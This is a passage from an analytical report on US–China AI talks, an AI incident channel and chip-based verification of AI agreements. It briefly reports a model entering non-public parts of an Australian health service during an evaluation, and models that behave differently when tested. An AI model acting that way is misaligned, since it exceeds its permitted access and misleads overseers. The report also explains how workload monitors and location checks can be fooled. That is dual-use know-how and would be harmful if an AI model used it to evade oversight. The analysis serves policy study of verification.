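China was noncommittal about when the dialogue would meet. On 28 September, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was willing to keep talking and stressed the central role of the United Nations, according to Xinhua's Japanese-language report *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). Ten days later, a reporter asked Guo's colleague Mao Ning for the date and whether senior officials would attend. Mao suggested asking the department responsible (Wallstreetcn, *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*).

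Treasury Secretary Bessent gave more detail in a New York speech on 10 November, covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He also said that they had agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents, and that Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue.

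Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Five days later, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri still described the next round of the AI dialogue as set for November, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the US–China AI dialogue discuss next?"). No public report of the round appears to have come out by early December. It may have been delayed, or the two sides may have met quietly. Trump and Xi have another chance to discuss it at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

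Bessent did report one result from Shenzhen. In a television interview on 20 November, he said the presidents had agreed "that humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two narrower versions from the same interview, which apply only to "major" military actions or operations. A rule for any military decision would cover a drone choosing a target, while a rule for major operations might let the drone choose targets without human involvement once a general had approved the campaign. Being "involved" is also a weaker requirement than the "human control" of 2024.

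Beijing seems to accept the general principle. Caixin headlined its report on the meeting with the message that the two countries should ensure AI always remains under human control. The headline does not mention military operations, so it does not confirm what Bessent described. Treating his account as equivalent to the Biden–Xi statement would be unwise until China publishes matching wording.

### What the channel still lacks

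The channel would have to handle accidents like a recent one at OpenAI. The company disclosed that in June 2026 one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. It said it had no evidence that the model had reached patients' records.

Suppose the service had belonged to a Chinese ministry. Chinese defenders would have seen an intrusion from American computers and had no way to tell whether it was a runaway test or espionage. To reassure them, OpenAI would first have had to notice the problem and tell the US government. An official would then have had to decide it was serious enough to report, and reach a Chinese counterpart with the authority to hold off a response. The counterpart would also have had to believe the explanation.

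The two governments have not said publicly how the channel would work. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing on who would staff it, which incidents would qualify, or what either side should do after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

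People on the Chinese side have noticed the same gaps. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), an account linked to China's state broadcaster, says the two sides first need to agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, and then on which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens to a side that fails to report. Citing people involved in the negotiations, it says that time was too short in September and that the two countries planned to discuss specifics in November.

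Consequences will be the hardest part to agree on. A government that reports an accident admits that its models are unsafe and may reveal their weaknesses to a rival. Penalties for failing to report would help only if the other side could detect unreported accidents. Governments could also use the channel to pass off a deliberate cyberattack as an accident. Technical records of what the model did would be more convincing than a phone call, but they might also reveal how the model works.

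At a discussion in Washington in October, Kyle Chan of Brookings proposed starting smaller, with "selective sharing". The two sides would exchange limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public, and add more over time. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment wanted technical exchanges on how to contain models and how to test those that behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, thought arms control was the wrong framework for now, because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data for it. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports all three views.

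Sheehan and Chan hoped the November round would lead to a regular dialogue and a way to communicate about incidents that might cross borders. Both aims were modest, and Chan thought them feasible, but there was no visible sign of either by early December.

### Whether China would answer

Existing crisis lines have a poor record. According to *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, published in the newsletter logogram, calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001. China also did not use the defence telephone link during Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 or the balloon incident of 2023. Even when both sides are willing, that link requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call, by which time an AI incident could be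 over.

Logogram treats this as a reason to build a dedicated channel, with staff who understand AI and can work faster than diplomats. That would solve the technical problems, but perhaps not the political one. In at least three of the four cases, China blamed the United States for the incident, and refusing to talk was a way of protesting. Beijing might well answer a call about a criminal group that had stolen a powerful model. But a conversation would matter most if Beijing thought an American model had just attacked a Chinese network, and then it would be less likely to answer.

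Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, looks to a different precedent, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1987. The centres operate around the clock and mainly handle routine notices, such as those that arms control treaties require. A channel that carries routine messages every week gives its staff practice, and using it does not signal alarm or weakness. Kelly and colleagues likewise argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before the first AI crisis. A US–China channel used only in emergencies would have the same weakness as the lines that China has ignored. Al-Sayed warns against copying the 1987 model's limitations. Missile launches are also much easier to define than AI incidents.

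### Whether talking helps the rival

Some of what the two sides learn in talks could help them compete. In July, former American officials presented this as a benefit, telling Chow that safety talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. China can presumably learn about America in the same way. That is a problem if one side learns much more than the other, but rivals who overestimate each other's hostility also need better information. The safest topics are probably those where a state can explain how it handles a danger without revealing how to build the system that causes it.

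Before the September summit, Asia Times (2026) reported, Chinese state media and commentators argued that Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand in AI. They pointed to the AI partnerships China had formed with 28 countries in July. Such a fear would have had some basis, since Bloomberg Intelligence estimated in October that the best Chinese models were about 3% behind American ones on benchmark scores, compared with 15% earlier in the year. But a government that is losing its lead may also have better reasons to talk, since it can no longer expect to manage the risks alone.

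A state could also use talks to buy time, but this works only if its rival holds back during them. The United States has not held back. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and his administration tightened chip controls in the week of the Shenzhen summit.

The Commerce Department announced the new rule on 16 November, and it took effect on the 19th, the day Trump and Xi met. AsiaOne reported that the rule further restricts China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. A few days after the summit, Caixin reported that Washington had also blacklisted several south-east Asian companies, one of them linked to the Chinese technology group Alibaba.

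In the interview after Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Bessent said the agreement on human involvement had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. These positions are consistent up to a point. Two states competing hard over chips can still both want to avoid an accidental war, as the superpowers did when they set up their hotline in 1963.

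The rule is less convincing as reassurance because, from Beijing, cutting off computing power looks like an attempt to keep China weak, whatever the two presidents say about human control. It costs American chip companies sales, which makes it more credible than a friendly statement, but it may not have changed many minds in China. Before the September summit, the commentators described by Asia Times had predicted that Washington would tighten its controls further, and thought this would only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. To shift that view, the United States would have had to do something they did not expect, such as holding the rule back until the AI dialogue had met.

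## Checking AI agreements through chips and data centres

Neither the United States nor China can check whether the other keeps humans in charge of its weapons, and the planned incident channel would depend on each side reporting its own accidents. Researchers who want agreements that rivals can verify have turned to compute, the chips and processing power that AI models need. Even a government that distrusts its rival could count the other's chips and, with the right equipment, find out roughly what they have been used for. The two countries have no agreement limiting compute, so these researchers are preparing for a treaty that may never be signed.

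### Why chips are easier to check than software

A state can show inspectors one copy of a trained AI model and hide another, but it cannot copy chips this way, and very few companies can make advanced ones. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that ASML alone builds the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and three firms supply the fast memory. Inspectors could track chips from the few factories that make them.

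Large groups of chips use a lot of power. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips draw about 10 megawatts around the clock and need cooling equipment that shows up in satellite images. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth listed limits on computing hardware among the possible ways to verify AI arms control, because software gives inspectors little to look at.

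A state that wants to train the largest models quickly needs a great many chips, which a rival has some chance of noticing. Suppose a training run takes 10²⁶ operations on 100,000 chips, and each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second but uses only 40% of that capacity. Together the chips do 4 × 10¹⁹ useful operations a second, so the run takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. On 1,000 chips it would take almost eight years.

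### One scheme, step by step

Two states might agree not to train any model above a certain size without safety tests. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a scheme for checking such an agreement, and later proposals build on it.

Each state first declares its data centres and the serial numbers of the chips in them. Inspectors compare this list with chipmakers' records and track every new chip from the factory, so that neither state can buy chips and leave them off the list.

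The chips then keep a log. At random moments, firmware (basic software built into the chip) briefly freezes the chip and copies the model weights in its memory, which are some of the numbers the model learns in training. Weights change at every step of training, so the copy can identify the run at that moment. The log keeps only a hash of the copy, a short code that does not reveal the weights but would be different if any of them changed.

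The state also stores a transcript of each training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. When inspectors pick a hash from a log, the state has to produce the matching transcript. The two sides then re-run parts of the training on computers they both trust, to check whether it produces the hashed weights. Shavit thought it plausible that nobody could fake a transcript convincingly, but left this as an open problem.

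Finally, inspectors examine randomly chosen chips, either in the data centre or at a neutral site. They check the serial numbers, read the hashes and look for tampering. A state with unlimited access to its own chips can probably defeat their security features, but doing so would usually leave physical damage.

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose, again for illustration, that 1% of a state's declared chips did undeclared work and that inspecting such a chip always reveals it. The chance that 300 random checks all miss is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so inspectors have about a 95% chance of finding at least one case. This holds for 100,000 chips or 10 million, as long as the share of cheating chips stays the same. If inspectors recognise only half of the violations they check, their chance falls to 78%.

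A state could train on a smaller share of its chips, but the training run would then take longer and go through more rounds of inspection. Shavit calculated that stretching out a run this way raises the chance of escaping detection by less than 5%.

Shavit also estimated how many inspectors would be needed worldwide. With 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would have to check about 232,000 a year to have a 90% chance of catching any training run of 10²⁵ operations within a month of its end. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, had 280 inspectors in 2021. Koopmanschap and Barten put the world's stock of leading AI chips at 20.2 million, which would roughly double the number of inspectors in Shavit's estimate.

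### What researchers have built and tested

Two surveys covered a wider range of methods. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, concluded that governments could count chips and install cameras straight away, but that most other methods needed years of research. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, described six layers of checks: security features inside chips, taps on the cables between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They thought each layer could eventually verify an agreement by itself, so a cheating state would have to evade all six. But they expected states to find ways around the technical layers until researchers made much more progress.

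By late 2026 the parts of such a scheme had reached very different stages.

| Part of the scheme | Progress |
|---|---|
| Counting chips on site | Possible now |
| Estimating a chip's location from how fast it replies | Rough prototype on an H100 |
| Recognising hidden training from a chip's electrical signals | Tested on individual chips |
| Limiting hidden work by measuring power | Measured on individual chips |
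| Tamper-resistant firmware that logs a chip's work | Does not exist yet |
| Recording all traffic in and out of a data centre | Design only |

Counting chips by inspection has limits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspections as ready to use, but notes that they need a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Inspectors can also be fooled. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe an American indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors say the group shipped real servers to China and replaced them with dummies that had genuine-looking labels and serial numbers, and that one of the men posed as a law firm's assistant during the inspection. Inspectors therefore need to switch the machines on to check that they are real.

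Most of the experiments try to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, a problem Shavit could not solve. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the electric current flowing into an Nvidia H200 chip. Their software identified training with 97% accuracy, even for families of models it had not encountered before. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, reached 98% across nine types of chip, using readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as temperature and power draw. When the operator spread a light form of training thinly among other work, detection fell to 43% in Rahman and Tajdari's study and to between 48% and 88% in Gargiulo and Kulp's, although a further test raised the latter to at least 98%.

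Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, reversed the method by recording the chip's supply current during permitted work and flagging anything that didn't match. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden between periods of ordinary use, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in almost nine hours. But its accuracy depends on honest recordings. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the half hour of recordings used to set the alarm level, the monitor completely missed one kind of hidden training and gave no sign of a fault. The test also used one chip and a very small model, while a real data centre runs many models on thousands of chips.

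Measuring how much work a chip did is harder than recognising the type of work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that the energy an operation uses on an A100, an older Nvidia chip, varies about twofold with the data, even when inspectors know which number format the chip is using. An operator can do the declared work with less energy and use the energy saved for secret work. In the worst case, inspectors with only a power meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's capacity for declared work. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format. Under the strictest conditions the paper considered, in which inspectors can also re-run the declared work, this figure fell to 5.9%. Power meters therefore look useful for cross-checking a declaration but weak on their own.

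In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a device that would sit where a data centre connects to the outside world and record a hash of everything that passes. An operator might still train a secret model inside, but could not send it out over the network without leaving a record. Inspectors would ask to check a random sample of messages, and 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of exposing an operator who misreported one message in a thousand. The researchers have not built the device, but expect that a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months.

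### How detection changes the choice

Verification can change the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, in which a state that arms alone gets 5. Let *d* be the chance that the other side catches a violation in time to respond, in which case both arm and get 2 each. Arming alone then yields an average of 5(1 − *d*) + 2*d*, or 5 − 3*d*. Holding back alone yields an average of 1(1 − *d*) + 2*d*, or 1 + *d*, because the state that kept the agreement may catch the violation in time to arm too.

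If *d* is below one third, arming alone still has a higher payoff than the 4 from shared restraint, so a state should arm whatever it believes about its rival. If *d* is above one third, the Prisoner's Dilemma becomes a Stag Hunt, and reassurance can work again. Restraint is then the better choice when *p* > (1 − *d*)/(2*d*), where *p* is again the chance that the rival holds back.

The table shows how confident a state has to be in its rival. The right-hand column is for a state that expects catastrophe if its rival gets ahead undetected, and so values that outcome at −4 instead of 1.

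| Chance of timely detection | Confidence needed, ordinary loss | Confidence needed, catastrophic loss |
|---|---|---|
| One third or less | No level is enough | No level is enough |
| 50% | 50% | 86% |
| 80% | 13% | 46% |
| 90% | 6% | 26% |

Fairly good verification could therefore support an agreement between states that barely trust each other. But a state that fears catastrophe may reasonably reject a verification system that satisfies other states.

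A cheating state would choose the route with the lowest risk of detection, so *d* is the risk on that route, not the 95% in the sampling example. If inspectors have a 95% chance of catching a violation on declared chips but only a 20% chance of finding a secret site, *d* is 20% and the state gains by arming. Detection also has to come early. Shavit's estimate allows inspectors a month after a training run ends, but by then the state has its model and can copy it. Shavit therefore proposes checking chips continuously and raising the alarm when a run reaches a fraction of the forbidden size.

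### Secret sites and smaller models

Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks the industry, have traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million leading chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace most of the rest, but that about a million might remain unaccounted for. A tenth of those would be enough for the 29-day run in the earlier example.

Satellites are good at spotting data centres above about 10 megawatts. Smaller ones have cooling equipment that looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and a site with 100 chips fits inside a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a state took trouble to hide them.

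Avellar and Grunewald write that the IAEA's early inspections concentrated on particular facilities, a mistake that helped Iraq keep a nuclear weapons programme secret in the late 1980s. The agency then began using a much wider range of information about each country. Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same for AI, with spies, intercepted communications and whistleblowers. A government can gather intelligence without its rival's permission, but other countries may find the evidence hard to check. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for data centres, though this does little about chips that went missing before tracking began.

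Progress in AI makes it easier to hide training. If better methods cut the compute needed for a dangerous model by a factor of ten, 10,000 chips could train it in 29 days, at a site near the smallest size that satellites can reliably find. Developers are also learning to spread training across several sites. Inspectors would then have to watch many more places, or the agreement would stop covering dangerous models. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting how fast groups of chips can exchange data with anything outside the group. A group of 128 chips could still answer users' questions but couldn't exchange data fast enough to join a large training run.

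None of this reveals what a state does with a model it was allowed to train. A developer could pass every inspection and then give the model to a military office that picks targets. Shavit acknowledged that the owner of a trained model can copy it undetectably and run it on ordinary consumer chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) left the detection of forbidden uses, including in nuclear systems and military research, to future work. Scher and Thiergart propose keeping models inside closely watched data centres, or designing them to refuse to break agreements. The first approach would not work for a drone that has to carry its own software, and the second works only if the owner leaves the refusals in place. Counting chips can limit how powerful a rival's models become, but it cannot show that humans still make the decision to use nuclear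 weapons.

### Inspections that expose secrets

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that inspections must reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that they endanger it. Agreements fail when no level of openness meets both conditions. Inspectors in an AI data centre might learn how a rival trains its models, find a way to steal them, or discover which military offices use them.

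A state's refusal to accept inspections is hard to interpret. Accepting them would be a credible signal that it means to comply, because a state planning to cheat would give up some of its chances to do so. Shavit treats a refusal as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit. But a state that means to comply may also refuse if it thinks inspectors will steal its models.

Hashes help because inspectors can check them without seeing the data behind them. Confidential computing goes further. The chip keeps a program and its data encrypted, even from the owner of the machine, and issues a signed statement of which program it ran. Inspectors could confirm that a model had taken an agreed safety test without access to the model. Nvidia's chips already support a version of this, but Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips could withstand a determined state. *AI Security Priorities* (2026)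 still finds a substantial gap between demonstrations of confidential computing and systems in everyday use.

China would also have to trust security features designed by an American company, and the United States would have the same problem with a Chinese chip. Baker and colleagues suggest separate monitoring devices that both sides examine before use. Cankaya and colleagues avoid the need for a jointly trusted processor by splitting the light in the optical cable that leads to the inspectors, so that the operator can see every message the inspectors receive. Such designs could ease the conflict Coe and Vaynman describe, but only if both governments' experts are convinced they work.

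### American rules on chip location

The United States is closest to adopting location checks, though its aim is to stop chips being smuggled to China. The checks time a signal from a server to a chip and back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A secret key inside the chip proves which chip is replying. Avellar and Grunewald warn that an owner could delay the replies to blur a chip's position, or use unusually direct cables to make it seem closer. The method also does not work while a chip is in a crate. As a backup, they suggest asking owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby American embassy within a day or two.

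The Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed unanimously in March 2026, would require some form of checking for exported AI chips within a year of becoming law. Rehman (2026) notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the Commerce Department could choose "periodic" audits instead of location signals. Owners would have time to move chips before an audit unless it came with little warning.

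Chipmakers have resisted the requirements, which their trade association called "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could meet them. At the end of November, Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are, as IANS reported in *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026).

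The bill may soon pass as part of the annual defence bill. In July, Senator Banks's office listed it among three chip bills that the Senate planned to include (*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to add three export-control bills. These are probably the same three. Congress has not yet voted on the final text.

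Avellar and Grunewald think such rules could test methods for a later international agreement. The rules would give engineers practice against smugglers, who have strong reasons to cheat. But they cover only chips that leave the United States, and the information goes to Americans. Under an agreement between rivals, China would also need to know where American chips are.
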